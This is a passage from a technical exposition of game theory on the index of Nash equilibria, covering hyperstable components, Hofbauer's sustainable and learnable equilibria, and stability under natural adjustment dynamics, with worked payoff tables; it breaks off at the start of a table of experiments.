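The theorem also means that we cannot use robustness to payoff changes to select some equilibria in a component over others. If we leave out part of a component, a small payoff change in some equivalent game can put all the equilibria near the component close to the omitted part. This fits the result in *Essential Equilibria* that the connected uniformly hyperstable sets are whole components.

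O'Neill's theorem allows any integers, whereas the version for games allows only +1 and −1. Pahl suggests that this version might extend to other integers, since isolated completely mixed equilibria can have any index.

### What the selected components contain

Since the indices sum to +1, a rule that keeps only components with nonzero index always selects at least one. It also meets several older standards, which mostly concern *trembles*, small probabilities that players choose strategies they did not intend.

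A *stable set*, as Kohlberg and Mertens define it, is a minimal closed set of equilibria such that the game still has an equilibrium near the set under all sufficiently small trembles. Small trembles have the same effect as certain small payoff changes, so every hyperstable component contains a stable set. Every hyperstable component also contains a *proper equilibrium*, which is a limit of profiles in which mistakes that lose more payoff are much less likely than mistakes that lose less. In any game tree with the same normal form, a proper equilibrium leads to a *sequential equilibrium*, in which players choose optimally even at points they do not expect to reach, given consistent beliefs about how play got there.

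If players always know all previous moves and the payoffs are generic, backward induction gives a single outcome. The component with that outcome is the only hyperstable one, as the 2004 draft notes. In the earlier tree, where player 1 chooses T or B and player 2 then chooses L or R, that outcome was B followed by L.

Pahl and Pimienta show that in generic signalling games, outcomes with nonzero index also pass two tests of how the receiver interprets an unexpected message. Under one of them, the Intuitive Criterion, the receiver rules out any sender type that could not gain from the message whatever the response, provided some other type could. In Beer-Quiche, when both types have quiche, the weak type gets 3 and could get at most 2 from beer. A receiver who sees beer should therefore infer that the sender is strong, and should not fight. The strong type would then switch to beer, so the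 outcome fails the test.

The other test, D1, is stricter. It rules out a type as the sender of a message if another type would gain from sending it under a larger set of responses. In the education example, suppose a low-ability worker with much education gets 1 from the low wage and 3.5 from the high one, instead of 0 and 2. Take again the outcome in which nobody gets much education and both types earn 3. The high type gains from getting much education if the probability of the high wage is above 1/2, and the low type gains if it is above 4/5. Since both types could gain, the outcome passes the Intuitive Criterion. It fails D1, which rules out the low type, so a worker with much education receives the high wage and the high type prefers to deviate.

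The index agrees with D1. In the worker's excluded game, if the employer offers the high wage with probability below 4/5, the worker's best deviation is for only the high type to get much education. If the probability is above 4/5, the best deviation is for both types to do so. The employer prefers the high wage in the first case and the low wage in the second, so the probability is 4/5 in the only equilibrium, and the worker's expected payoff is 3.24. Since this is more than 3, the supporting polytope contains no equilibrium and the outcome has index 0.

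### Trembles and payoff changes

A stable set can lie in a component with index 0. Hauk and Hurkens discuss an example by Eric van Damme from 1989, in which player 1 can stay out for payoffs of (2, 2) or enter this game:

| | L | C | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | 3, 3 | 0, 2 | 3, 0 |
| B | 0, 0 | 3, 2 | 0, 3 |

After entry, (T, L) is a strict equilibrium that gives player 1 a payoff of 3, and two mixed equilibria give player 1 a payoff of 1.5. The Out component therefore has index 0, yet it contains a stable set of two equilibria. In the first, player 2 plays L with probability 2/3 and C with probability 1/3, and in the second, the probabilities are reversed. Player 2 is indifferent between L and C if player 1 plays T twice as often as B. If trembles produce too little T, the first equilibrium survives, because player 1 is indifferent there between T and Out and can add some T. If they produce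 too little B, the second survives because player 1 is indifferent there between B and Out and can add some B.

By contrast, a small bonus for L when player 1 stays out leaves no equilibrium near the Out component. Player 1 stays out only if player 2 plays C with probability between 1/3 and 2/3. With the bonus, player 2 is willing to play C only if player 1 sometimes plays T and sometimes B. Both would then need an expected payoff of 2, the same as Out, but their expected payoffs always add up to 3. The component therefore has index zero, and a rule that requires a nonzero index selects (T, L).

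Some arguments for stability start from principles of rational play. Govindan and Wilson (2006), in *Sufficient conditions for stable equilibria*, prove that a refinement selects a stable subset if it is unaffected by adding duplicates and satisfies a strong form of backward induction, which excludes dominated choices at every point in the tree. However, van Damme's example shows that a stable set can have an outcome with index 0.

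Francesc Dilmé (2024) calls an outcome *sequentially stable* if, for every small tremble in the players' behaviour, some small payoff change produces an equilibrium with nearly the same outcome. Hyperstability is stricter about payoffs because it requires an equilibrium to remain after every small payoff change. Staying out in van Damme's game is sequentially stable because the mixed equilibria after entry persist under small trembles and give player 1 only 1.5, compared with 2 for staying out.

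Newer concepts also start from payoff-robustness. Pahl's examples, both from 2025, are the work of Ritzberger, Weibull and Peter Wikman on *solid outcomes* and an axiomatic paper by Govindan and Wilson.

### Dominated strategies and multiple selections

A hyperstable component can contain equilibria in which a player uses a *weakly dominated* strategy, one that is never better than some alternative and sometimes worse. Suppose player 1 can end the game with T, which gives both players 4, or play B. After B, player 2 chooses between L, which gives both players 3, and R, which gives both 1. In every equilibrium, player 1 plays T, and player 2 can plan to play L, R or any mixture of them. These equilibria form the game's only component, which therefore has index +1. The component includes (T, R), even though L weakly dominates R.

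We cannot discard this profile and keep the rest. If player 2 gets a bonus of 0.01 for choosing R, regardless of what player 1 does, (T, R) becomes the game's only equilibrium, so any payoff-robust set must include it. Wilson argued in 1997 that one should first select a robust component and then look inside it for equilibria without dominated strategies. Here the order doesn't affect the outcome, since player 1 plays T throughout the component.

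More than one component may have a nonzero index, as in the Battle of the Sexes, where all three equilibria are hyperstable. An outside option does not always help. In a second game by Hauk and Hurkens, player 1 can stay out for a payoff of 3 or enter this game:

| | L | C | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | 6, 6 | 2, 2 | 0, 7 |
| M | 2, 2 | 6, 6 | 0, 0 |
| B | 0, 0 | 7, 0 | 1, 1 |

The game after entry has three equilibria. Player 1 gets 4 if player 1 mixes T and M equally and player 2 mixes L and C equally, 8/3 if both players mix all three strategies equally, and 1 at (B, R). Only the first equilibrium gives player 1 more than staying out, so forward induction favours entry. Player 2 should infer that player 1 expects to get 4, and every best reply to player 1's mixture of T and M gives player 1 an expected payoff of 4. But the first equilibrium has index −1, so the Out component has index +2,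 and both are hyperstable.

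## Index +1 and equilibria that can be made unique

All three equilibria of the Battle of the Sexes have a nonzero index, but requiring a positive index removes the mixed one. Myerson (1996), in *Sustainable equilibria in culturally familiar games*, gave an informal reason for removing it. Suppose two strangers play the game in a society where many other pairs have played it before. They know how people usually play it, so an equilibrium is a kind of social norm. Myerson calls an equilibrium *sustainable* if it could be the norm in some society. Either pure equilibrium could be the norm, but in Myerson's view the mixed one could not.

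Myerson considered two existing concepts as possible definitions, both consistent with this judgement about the Battle of the Sexes. *Persistent equilibria*, introduced by Ehud Kalai and Dov Samet (1984), belong to the smallest blocks of strategies for which players who start near the block always have a best reply inside it. According to Govindan and colleagues, Myerson rejected this concept because adding duplicate strategies can change which equilibria are persistent, which violates invariance.

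The other candidate was *evolutionary stability*, a concept from biology. A strategy is evolutionarily stable if it does better against every slightly different strategy than the other strategy does against itself. Many games have no such strategy. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, playing each option with probability 1/3 gives an expected payoff of 0 against every strategy, and every strategy gets 0 against itself.

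Myerson conjectured that the index determines whether an equilibrium is sustainable, and speculated that one might develop an index theory for equilibria from fixed-point theory. Gül, Pearce and Stacchetti had already developed such a theory, as had Ritzberger.

### Hofbauer's definition

In 2003, Josef Hofbauer proposed a precise definition of a sustainable equilibrium, based on two principles. First, if a game has only one equilibrium, that equilibrium is sustainable. Second, adding or deleting strategies that are inferior replies to an equilibrium does not change whether it is sustainable. An equilibrium is therefore sustainable if adding and deleting such strategies alone can turn the game into one where it is the only equilibrium. Hofbauer conjectured that a regular equilibrium is sustainable exactly when its index is +1.

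Govindan and colleagues illustrate the definition with a Battle of the Sexes in which (t, l) pays (3, 2) and (b, r) pays (2, 3). They add a strategy x for player 1 and a strategy y for player 2:

| | l | y | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| t | 3, 2 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |
| x | 1, 0 | −1, −1 | 4, −2 |
| b | 0, 0 | −2, 4 | 2, 3 |

Both new strategies are inferior replies to (t, l). Strategy x gives player 1 a payoff of 1 against l, while t gives 3. Strategy y gives player 2 a payoff of 1 against t, while l gives 2.

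We can now eliminate strategies that are strictly worse than another strategy whatever the opponent does, since no equilibrium uses them:

1. x pays more than b in every column (1 against 0, −1 against −2 and 4 against 2), so b goes.
2. y pays more than r in every row (1 against 0, −1 against −2 and 4 against 3), so r goes.
3. In the remaining game, t pays more than x (3 against 1 and 0 against −1) and l pays more than y (2 against 1 and 0 against −1), so x and y go too.

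Only (t, l) is left. The same construction works for any strict equilibrium, with one new strategy per player. For two-player games, von Schemde needs only one new strategy in total. In this example, we could leave out x and give player 1 a payoff of 1 from t and 0 from b against y. Then y still eliminates r, after which t is better than b, and l is better than y.

Both pure equilibria pass the test, which applies to one equilibrium at a time, so the new strategies do not show that (t, l) is a better norm than (b, r). In the enlarged game, a society that plays (b, r) would abandon it, since x gives player 1 a payoff of 4 against r. But we could instead add two strategies that make (b, r) the only equilibrium.

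### Why index −1 fails

The mixed equilibrium cannot be made the only one by adding and deleting inferior replies. These changes would leave its index at −1, but a game's only equilibrium has index +1 because the indices sum to +1. By the same argument, every sustainable equilibrium has index +1, for any number of players.

A failed attempt makes the obstacle visible. In the mixed equilibrium, player 1 plays t with probability 3/5 and player 2 gets 6/5. Let us give player 2 two new strategies, u to lure player 2 away from (t, l) and v to do the same at (b, r):

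| | l | r | u | v |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| t | 3, 2 | 0, 0 | 0, 3 | 1, −10 |
| b | 0, 0 | 2, 3 | 1, −5 | 0, 4 |

Against the mixture with 3/5 on t, u pays player 2 −1/5 and v pays −22/5, so both are inferior replies to the mixed equilibrium. Neither pure equilibrium survives. However, two new equilibria have replaced them:

| Probability of t | Player 2's best reply | Player 1's best reply to that |
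|---|---|---|
| below 1/11 | v | t |
| between 1/11 and 3/5 | r | b |
| between 3/5 and 5/6 | l | t |
| above 5/6 | u | b |

Each probability where the last column changes gives an equilibrium, because player 2 can mix the two neighbouring best replies to make player 1 indifferent. The equilibria at 1/11 and 5/6 have index +1, and the one at 3/5 still has index −1.

Other choices of columns would not help. Just above 3/5, player 1 prefers t. If this preference lasts up to probability 1, there is an equilibrium in which player 1 plays t for certain. If it changes before that, there is an equilibrium at the point of change. Similarly, there must be another equilibrium below 3/5.

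### Mixed equilibria with index +1

At a mixed equilibrium with index +1, player 1's preferences change in the opposite direction, and this obstacle disappears. Von Schemde gives an example with three columns, to which we can add the fourth:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | New |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T | 1, 3 | 0, 2 | 1, 0 | 0, 4 |
| B | 0, 0 | 1, 2 | 0, 3 | 1, 0 |

Without the new column, player 2's best reply is column 3 when T has probability below 1/3, column 2 between 1/3 and 2/3, and column 1 above 2/3. Player 1 prefers T against column 3, B against column 2, and T against column 1. The game therefore has equilibria where T has probability 1/3 (index +1), 2/3 (index −1) and 1 (index +1).

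The new column is player 2's best reply when T has probability above 1/2, and player 1's best reply to that column is B. So against player 2's best replies, player 1 now prefers T when the probability of T is below 1/3 and B when it is above 1/3. The only remaining equilibrium is the one where T has probability 1/3. At that equilibrium, the new column gives player 2 an expected payoff of 4/3, less than the 2 from columns 2 and 3.

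If player 1 has three strategies, we need a triangle instead of a line. Von Schemde divides it into regions labelled with player 1's best replies, arranged so that the equilibria are the points where all three labels meet. Around each such point, the labels appear in one of two cyclic orders. If the order is the same as around the edge of the triangle, the index is +1, and we can extend the three regions to the edge without all three meeting again. If the order is reversed, the index is −1, and extending the regions must create more points where all three meet. We can produce the required regions by adding columns, using player 2's payoffs to determine where each column is a best reply and player 1's payoffs to determine the labels there.

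The extension is harder to picture in more dimensions, but it is possible for the same reason. Von Schemde's thesis uses it to prove that an equilibrium of a nondegenerate two-player game has index +1 exactly when we can make it the only equilibrium by adding strategies, and that adding strategies for one player is enough. In the version that von Schemde and Bernhard von Stengel published in 2008, the number of new strategies is at most three times the number of pure strategies in the original game.

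The completely mixed equilibrium of the three-strategy matching game also has index +1. Von Schemde makes it unique by adding three strategies for player 2:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | x | y | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10, 10 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 11 | 10, 5 | 0, −10 |
| 2 | 0, 0 | 10, 10 | 0, 0 | 0, −10 | 0, 11 | 10, 5 |
| 3 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 10, 10 | 10, 5 | 0, −10 | 0, 11 |

If player 1 plays each row with probability 1/3, each new strategy gives player 2 a payoff of only 2, compared with 10/3 for the old ones, so player 2 has no reason to switch. Each pure equilibrium disappears because one of the new strategies gives player 2 11 instead of 10. The equilibria that mix two strategies disappear too. For example, if player 1 mixes rows 1 and 2 equally, columns 1 and 2 each give player 2 only 5, while y gives 8.

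### The proof for any number of players

With more than two players, payoffs are not linear in the opponents' strategies taken together, so the polytope methods do not apply. Govindan and colleagues instead start from a fixed-point map and turn it into a game. Their running example is the matching game with strategies A and B. They again consider only profiles in which both players choose A with the same probability x, and they aim to make x = 1 the only equilibrium.

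We first remove the other fixed points of Nash's map. We keep the map for x between 2/3 and 1. It sends 2/3 to 0.7, so we can replace it by the constant 0.7 for all smaller x. The new graph lies above the diagonal everywhere to the left of 1, so the fixed points at 0 and 1/2 are gone. In higher dimensions, the Hopf Extension Theorem, a result from algebraic topology, guarantees that such a change is possible. It applies because the chosen equilibrium has index +1, so the indices of the others sum to 0. We could not keep the map near x = 1/2 and remove the other two fixed points, because the graph rises above the diagonal there and has to come back down.

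The new map then determines the bonuses. In the example, A gets a bonus just large enough to make it better than B whenever x is at most 2/3, and the bonus shrinks to 0 as x rises to 3/4. With these bonuses, x = 1 would be the only equilibrium.

But the definition only lets us add strategies, not change the payoffs of the old ones. The proof lets each player make a side bet on the opponent's strategy. In the example, the bet pays 1 if the opponent plays B and loses 1/7 if the opponent plays A, so it is profitable when the opponent plays A with probability below 7/8. At x = 1 the bet loses money, so every strategy that includes it is an inferior reply to the chosen equilibrium. At x = 0 and x = 1/2 the bet is profitable, so each player does better by taking it.

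A player receives the bonuses only when the opponent bets. If both players bet, both receive the bonuses and therefore play A, but then their bets lose money. So in the only equilibrium, nobody bets and both players play A. With more than two players, each can bet against any of the others. Any other equilibrium differs from the chosen isolated one in the strategies of at least two players, so every player has an opponent worth betting against.

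The bonuses still vary with the mixed strategies in a way that an ordinary payoff table can't reproduce directly. To deal with this, the proof uses the small cells and convex penalties that Govindan and Wilson used for hyperstability. Unlike the two-player proof, it gives no bound on the number of new strategies, because the Hopf theorem shows only that a suitable map exists.

The equilibrium must be isolated for the proof to work, but its determinant may be 0. Govindan and colleagues therefore show that, in any finite game, we can make an equilibrium unique by adding inferior replies exactly when it is isolated and has index +1.

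### Games without a sustainable equilibrium

Every regular game has a sustainable equilibrium, because its indices are all +1 or −1 and sum to +1. Other games may have none.

A non-isolated equilibrium σ is never sustainable. Other equilibria lie arbitrarily close to it, and those close enough use only best replies to σ, which we may not delete. To make σ unique, we would therefore have to add strategies that give some player a profitable deviation from equilibria arbitrarily close to σ. By continuity, at least one of these strategies would also be a best reply to σ, which we may not add. In the entry game, for example, (In-L, ℓ) is sustainable but no equilibrium in the Out segment is.

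Sustainability excludes too many equilibria in game trees. In the earlier tree where player 1 can end the game with payoffs (4, 4), all equilibria lead to the same outcome, but none is sustainable because they form a segment.

We could instead call a set of equilibria sustainable if we can make it the game's whole set of equilibria by adding and deleting strategies that are inferior replies to all of its members. A connected sustainable set must be an entire component with index +1. But some games have no component with index +1. Hauk and Hurkens's second game, for example, has two components, with indices −1 and +2. Govindan and colleagues add a third player and more strategies to this game so that only one equilibrium of the +2 component survives. The resulting game has exactly two equilibria, with indices −1 and +2, and neither is sustainable.

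One might try to make more equilibria sustainable by allowing the deletion of unused best replies as well. The following game shows why this would go wrong:

| | l | r |
|---|---|---|
| t | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| b | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

At (b, r), the strategies t and l are unused best replies. Deleting them would leave (b, r) as the only profile, so it would count as sustainable even though t weakly dominates b and l weakly dominates r. Govindan and colleagues also give a three-player game with a single equilibrium. Deleting the unused best replies there leaves a two-strategy matching game, in which the same equilibrium is the mixed one and its index is −1 instead of +1.

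### Axioms for a positive index

No definition of this kind gives every game a solution, so Govindan and colleagues use axioms in their 2021 preprint. For games in which every equilibrium is isolated and has index +1 or −1, they require that a solution exists and that adding or deleting inferior replies does not change whether an equilibrium is a solution. The smallest selection that meets both requirements is the set of equilibria with index +1.

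For all other games, they extend this selection using three further axioms:

- *Connectedness*: each solution is a connected set of equilibria.
- *Invariance*: equivalent games have equivalent solutions.
- *Robustness*: every game with slightly changed payoffs has a solution near each solution of the original game.

Selecting the components with positive index satisfies all of these axioms. Govindan and colleagues leave open whether the axioms also allow a different selection, which consists of the equilibria with index +1 in the games above and all components with nonzero index in all other games.

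They therefore combine invariance and robustness into a stronger axiom, *uniform robustness*. It resembles uniform hyperstability, except that the changed game must have a nearby solution, not just a nearby equilibrium. Together with connectedness, this axiom requires every solution to be a component with positive index. If a component has negative index, we can add duplicates and change the payoffs slightly so that all equilibria near it are isolated and have index −1. None of these is a solution of the changed game, so the axiom fails.

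This theorem extends the judgment about isolated equilibria to larger components, but it is not a separate argument for that judgment. The mixed equilibrium of the Battle of the Sexes has index −1, so anyone who accepts it as a solution has no reason to reject a component merely because its index is negative.

Govindan and Wilson (2025), in *Axiomatic Equilibrium Selection in Generic Extensive-Form Games*, use other axioms, which do not exclude negative indices. They require every solution to contain a *quasi-perfect equilibrium*, in which players choose optimally at every point of the tree while allowing for small mistakes by their opponents, and to stay the same when we add irrelevant strategies or players. With a sufficiently broad definition of "irrelevant", the solutions in generic game trees are sets associated with components of nonzero index. So backward induction and invariance can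 justify excluding index 0, but excluding index −1 requires something like Myerson's idea of a norm.

Govindan and Wilson also report that Pahl and Pimienta have extended their result on hyperstability from two-player game trees to generic trees with any number of players. This is relevant to the preprint's question of whether separate axioms of invariance and robustness would be enough in generic game trees. Together, the two axioms make a solution hyperstable, so in such trees they already exclude components with index 0.

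### Independent games and the journal version

The preprint's abstract presents the axiomatic extension as the second main result. The abstract of the 2023 journal version instead presents a problem with sustainable equilibria and a proposed remedy. Govindan and colleagues note there that sustainable equilibria violate Mertens's *decomposition* axiom. This axiom requires that if two independent games are played side by side, the solutions of the combined game are the combinations of a solution of one with a solution of the other.

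The problem appears when two pairs play independent Battles of the Sexes. The mixed equilibrium of each game is not sustainable, but the profile in which both pairs play it has index +1 in the combined four-player game, so that profile is sustainable. The strategies added to make it unique must link the two games, since otherwise they would also make the mixed equilibrium of a single Battle of the Sexes unique. It is hard to see why two pairs who don't interact could sustain a norm that neither could sustain alone. The journal version proposes a refinement, *strongly sustainable equilibria*, to correct this, and shows that every regular game has one.

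### How much the criterion rules out

Older refinements, such as proper equilibria and stable sets, exclude no equilibria in a generic normal-form game. Du (2026), in *A Note on Learnable Nash Equilibrium*, describes the index +1 criterion as removing roughly half of them. In such a game, the criterion always keeps one more equilibrium than it removes, so it selects a single equilibrium only when the game has just one.

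In the matching game with ten strategies, 512 of the 1,023 equilibria have index +1. Only ten of these are pure. In the other 502, the players mix three, five, seven or nine strategies and often fail to match. In the game with three strategies, the criterion excludes the equilibria that mix two strategies but keeps the one that mixes all three, even though it gives both players a lower payoff.

Myerson's original idea does not support this distinction. A society that could settle on matching at one strategy would be unlikely to settle on choosing at random among all three. The completely mixed equilibrium counts as sustainable because of Hofbauer's first principle, that a game's only equilibrium is sustainable. It is the only equilibrium of the enlarged game with x, y and z, but pure best replies in that game cycle from row 1 to x, row 3, z, row 2, y and back to row 1. Being the only equilibrium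 does not by itself make such a profile a plausible norm.

In *Tenable Strategy Blocks and Settled Equilibria* (2015), Myerson and Weibull take a different approach to familiar games. They consider blocks of conventional strategies that no player wants to leave when the others are likely to follow the convention. A *settled* equilibrium uses only strategies from a smallest block of this kind. In the matching game, each pure equilibrium forms a block by itself, so the completely mixed equilibrium is not settled. Govindan and colleagues note that it is not persistent either, and suggest using one of these concepts to choose among the components with positive index. At least persistence is compatible with requiring a positive index. The indices of the equilibria in each of Kalai and Samet's smallest blocks sum to +1, so every such block contains equilibria from a component with positive index.

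## The index and stability under learning and adjustment

A social norm lasts only if people return to it after small disturbances. Whether they return depends on how they adjust their behaviour, which nobody knows exactly. The index is useful because it rules out some equilibria under every adjustment process in a very broad class.

### The replicator dynamics

The best-known adjustment process comes from biology. Imagine a large population for each player's role, in which each member always plays the same pure strategy. Let σ(s) be the share of a population that plays s, and suppose that

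rate of change of σ(s) = σ(s) × (payoff from s − the population's average payoff).

This is the *replicator dynamics*. Strategies that do better than average spread, and the others decline.

In the Battle of the Sexes, let p be the share of L and q the share of r. The share p changes at the rate p(1 − p)(3 − 4q), and q changes at the rate q(1 − q)(3 − 4p). Near (L, ℓ), where p = 1 and q = 0, the shares of R and r both shrink towards 0. At the mixed equilibrium, p = q = 3/4. If p rises slightly above 3/4 and q falls slightly below it, p keeps rising and q keeps falling.

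An equilibrium or a component is *asymptotically stable* if play that starts close enough to it stays close and converges to it. Under the replicator dynamics, (L, ℓ) and (R, r) are asymptotically stable and the mixed equilibrium is not.

In *The Nash Field*, Ritzberger and Vogelsberger (1990) used the equations that define regular equilibria to assign a direction of movement to every strategy profile. They interpreted the resulting vector field as an evolutionary process and related its stability to whether equilibria are self-enforcing. Ritzberger used approximations of this field to extend the index to components in 1994, so the index of a component was connected to dynamics from the start.

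### The Euler characteristic test

Demichelis and Ritzberger, in *From evolutionary to strategic stability* (2003), proved a general theorem about such processes. Call an adjustment process *natural* if it meets two conditions:

- No player's strategy ever moves in a direction that lowers that player's expected payoff against the others' current strategies.
- Play is at rest exactly at the Nash equilibria.

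The theorem states that if a component is asymptotically stable under some natural process, its index equals its Euler characteristic.

The *Euler characteristic* of a set is a number that depends only on the set's shape. To compute it, we divide the set into corners, edges, triangles and higher-dimensional pieces, then take the number of corners minus the number of edges plus the number of triangles, and so on with alternating signs. A point has Euler characteristic 1, a segment 2 − 1 = 1, and a filled triangle 3 − 3 + 1 = 1. Every convex set has Euler characteristic 1. A loop of six segments has 6 − 6 = 0, and the surface of a tetrahedron has 4 − 6 + 4 = 2.

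(The replicator dynamics does not quite meet the second condition. It is also at rest at (L, r) in the Battle of the Sexes, because a strategy with share 0 never appears. The theorem still applies, since adding a tiny amount of another natural process removes these extra rest points.)

For a regular equilibrium, the theorem follows from the signs of eigenvalues. Suppose players move in the direction f(σ) − σ for some smooth Nash map f. If small deviations from the equilibrium shrink exponentially, all eigenvalues of the Jacobian of f(σ) − σ there have negative real parts. The Jacobian of the displacement σ − f(σ) then has eigenvalues with positive real parts, so its determinant is positive and the index is +1.

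McLennan outlines the general proof. Its first part shows that every natural process gives a component its usual index. Away from equilibrium, Nash's map always moves some player towards a higher payoff, so we can gradually turn any natural process into the one defined by Nash's map without creating new rest points. Demichelis and Germano had already concluded from their own result on indices that many equilibria are unstable under any dynamics.

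The second part uses the map Φ_t, which sends each profile near a stable component to the profile the players reach after time t. No path near the component returns to its starting point, except at equilibria, so the index of Φ_t is the same for every t > 0. For small t, this index equals that of the component. For large t, Φ_t carries a whole neighbourhood so close to the component that we can move the resulting points continuously onto it without changing the index.

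Reducing t to 0 while keeping the slide leaves a map that slides nearby points onto the component and does not move the component itself. The index of this map is the component's Euler characteristic. If the component is a single point, the map is constant and its index is +1.

### Which components pass

| Component | Shape | Index | Euler characteristic | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any strict equilibrium | point | +1 | 1 | yes |
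| Mixed equilibrium of the Battle of the Sexes | point | −1 | 1 | no |
| Out component of the entry game | segment | 0 | 1 | no |
| Equilibria of the Kohlberg–Mertens game | loop | +1 | 0 | no |

No isolated equilibrium with index −1 is asymptotically stable. The Out component isn't either, because play can leave it near one end of the segment. Suppose player 2 plays r with probability slightly below 1/3 and player 1 occasionally plays In-L. In-L gives player 1 a higher payoff than Out, so player 1 plays it more often. Player 2 then does better with ℓ than with r, and play moves to (In-L, ℓ).

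In the middle of the segment, by contrast, player 1 soon stops entering. For example, if player 2 plays r with probability 3/4, In-L gives player 1 a payoff of only 3/4. Player 1 can therefore stay out for some time. But player 2 has almost no reason to keep any particular plan, and random changes may eventually bring the probability of r down to 1/3.

A component with index 0 can also pass the test if its Euler characteristic is 0. McLennan discusses an example by Dieter Balkenborg and Dries Vermeulen. In its smallest version, three players each choose heads or tails. Everyone gets 0 if all three choices are the same, and 1 otherwise.

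In one equilibrium, all players choose heads with probability 1/2 and have an expected payoff of 3/4. In every other equilibrium, two players make different choices with certainty and the third can do anything. These equilibria form a loop of six segments. The completely mixed equilibrium has index +1, so the loop has index 0. The loop is nevertheless asymptotically stable under the replicator dynamics, which raises the common payoff towards its maximum of 1. A rule that keeps only components with nonzero index would exclude the loop and leave only the equilibrium with payoff 3/4.

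The loop's index of 0 still matters because a small change in payoffs can remove every equilibrium near it. This happens if the players are arranged in a circle and each gets a tiny bonus for matching the previous player. On each segment, the player who was indifferent now prefers one action, and moving toward it leads to the next segment. But under the replicator dynamics, play that starts close to the loop stays close and circulates around it, so everyone still gets nearly 1. Demichelis and Ritzberger point out that, more generally, a small change in the dynamics can remove the rest points near a component whose Euler characteristic is 0. They also show that a component that passes the test contains a stable set if its Euler characteristic is not 0.

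Ritzberger and Weibull (1995), in *Evolutionary Selection in Normal–Form Games*, obtained a related result for *faces*, the sets of profiles in which players use only a given subset of their pure strategies. If a face is asymptotically stable under all dynamics in a certain class, it contains a payoff-robust component.

### An unstable equilibrium with index +1

An index of +1 does not guarantee that an equilibrium is stable. Govindan and colleagues credit Hofbauer with observing that the completely mixed equilibrium of the three-strategy matching game, which has index +1, is unstable under all natural dynamics.

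The two players always get the same payoff in this game, and under a natural process it never falls, because neither player's adjustment lowers it. This common payoff is a *potential*, a function that rises whenever a player makes a profitable change. It is 10/3 at the completely mixed equilibrium. If both players shift to choosing the first strategy with probability 0.4 and each of the others with probability 0.3, it rises to 3.4, so they can never return to the equilibrium. The same is true for smaller shifts towards the first strategy.

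If the players always use the same mixture, as when members of one population play each other, the completely mixed equilibrium gives the lowest possible payoff. After any small change in the population's mixture, payoffs rise and the mixture moves further from the equilibrium. The index does not reflect this instability because the signs of the two escape directions cancel.

### Learnable equilibria

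Hofbauer called an equilibrium *learnable* if it is asymptotically stable under at least one process in which adjustments never lower payoffs. In 2003 he announced that an equilibrium of a generic two-player game is learnable exactly when its index is +1. According to Du, no proof ever appeared. The theorem of Demichelis and Ritzberger implies that every learnable equilibrium has index +1. Du proved the converse in 2026 for generic symmetric games played within a single population.

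Matching pennies shows how an equilibrium can be stable under one natural process but not another. Let x and y be the probabilities that players 1 and 2 play heads, minus 1/2. Player 1 wants to match, so gains by raising x when y is positive, while player 2 gains by lowering y when x is positive. If x changes at the rate y and y at the rate −x, play circles the equilibrium forever.

Now suppose each player moves slightly faster when returning towards 1/2 than when moving away from it:

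rate of change of x = (1 − xy)y,
rate of change of y = −(1 + xy)x.

Both players still move only in directions that raise their own payoffs. But x² + y² now falls at the rate 4x²y², so play spirals inwards.

Du's proof uses a similar idea. Near a completely mixed equilibrium, small changes in the population's mixture produce payoff differences. The population can move in the direction of these differences, which raises payoffs, and also at right angles to them, which leaves payoffs unchanged. With three strategies and index +1, a large enough sideways movement of the right kind turns an outward spiral into an inward one. With more strategies, Du splits the space of mixtures into blocks of one or two dimensions. Index +1 means that an even number of real eigenvalues correspond to outward movement, so Du can pair them and treat each pair like the three-strategy case.

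The three-strategy matching game is an exception because its payoffs are too symmetric for sideways movement to help. A slight change removes this symmetry. If a match pays 1, and strategy 1 earns 0.01 against strategy 2, strategy 2 earns 0.01 against strategy 3, and strategy 3 earns 0.01 against strategy 1, the completely mixed equilibrium becomes learnable. But in the coordinates of Du's construction, the sideways movement must be more than 132 times as large as the movement towards higher payoffs. If the 0.01 payoffs are reduced to 0.001, the sideways movement must be more than 1,300 times as large.

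Players have no obvious reason to adjust in this way. An equilibrium is learnable if some suitable process exists, even one designed only for that equilibrium of that game. Learnability is therefore a weak reason to accept an equilibrium, though its absence is a strong reason to reject one.

The process for matching pennies is also unrealistic because player 1 has to know that 1/2 is the right probability of heads, and this number depends on player 2's payoffs. A learning rule is *uncoupled* if it does not depend on the other players' payoffs. As So and Ma (2025) explain in *Learnable Mixed Nash Equilibria are Collectively Rational*, Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell proved in 2003 that no uncoupled rule can make all equilibria asymptotically stable. For certain classes of learning rules, only strict equilibria are asymptotically stable.

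So and Ma therefore consider a weaker kind of stability, which allows play to circle an equilibrium without approaching it. They show that at a mixed equilibrium with a strong form of this stability, no nearby joint change of strategies makes every player better off, if we ignore the parts of each player's payoff that the player cannot influence. The mixed equilibrium of matching pennies and the completely mixed equilibrium of the three-strategy matching game both have index +1, but only the first has this property. In the three-strategy game, both players gain by shifting towards the same strategy.

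### Hofbauer's second conjecture

Some equilibria with index +1 are unstable. But in addition to his conjecture about sustainable equilibria, Hofbauer also conjectured that every regular game has at least one equilibrium with index +1 that is asymptotically stable under some natural dynamics.

The second conjecture would be false without the word "regular". The second game by Hauk and Hurkens, which is not regular, has two components. One is a mixed equilibrium with index −1, and the other is a convex set with index +2 in which player 1 stays out. Both have Euler characteristic 1, which differs from their index, so neither can be asymptotically stable under a natural process.

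Govindan and colleagues described the conjecture as open in 2021. Du's theorem implies it for generic symmetric two-player games within a single population, because the indices of the symmetric equilibria sum to +1, so at least one has index +1 and is learnable. None of these works settles the question for games with more players.

### The index +1 principle

McLennan turns the theorem of Demichelis and Ritzberger into a general rule for economics, the *index +1 principle*. It combines two claims:

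1. People will not repeatedly play an isolated equilibrium unless it is stable under some natural adjustment process.
2. An isolated equilibrium that is stable under such a process has index +1.

The first claim is an empirical hypothesis. The second is a theorem for games, and McLennan proves a version of it for market prices that never move directly against excess demand.

McLennan also shows that the principle does not depend on small details of a model. Suppose a larger game has many players and strategies, each corresponding to a player or strategy in a simpler game, and the payoffs are almost the same. Then the equilibria of the larger game that correspond to a component of the simpler game have the same total index as that component.

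No experiment was designed to test the principle, but McLennan reviews several that bear on it:

| Experiment | Equilibrium that the principle excludes | Result |
|---|---|---|
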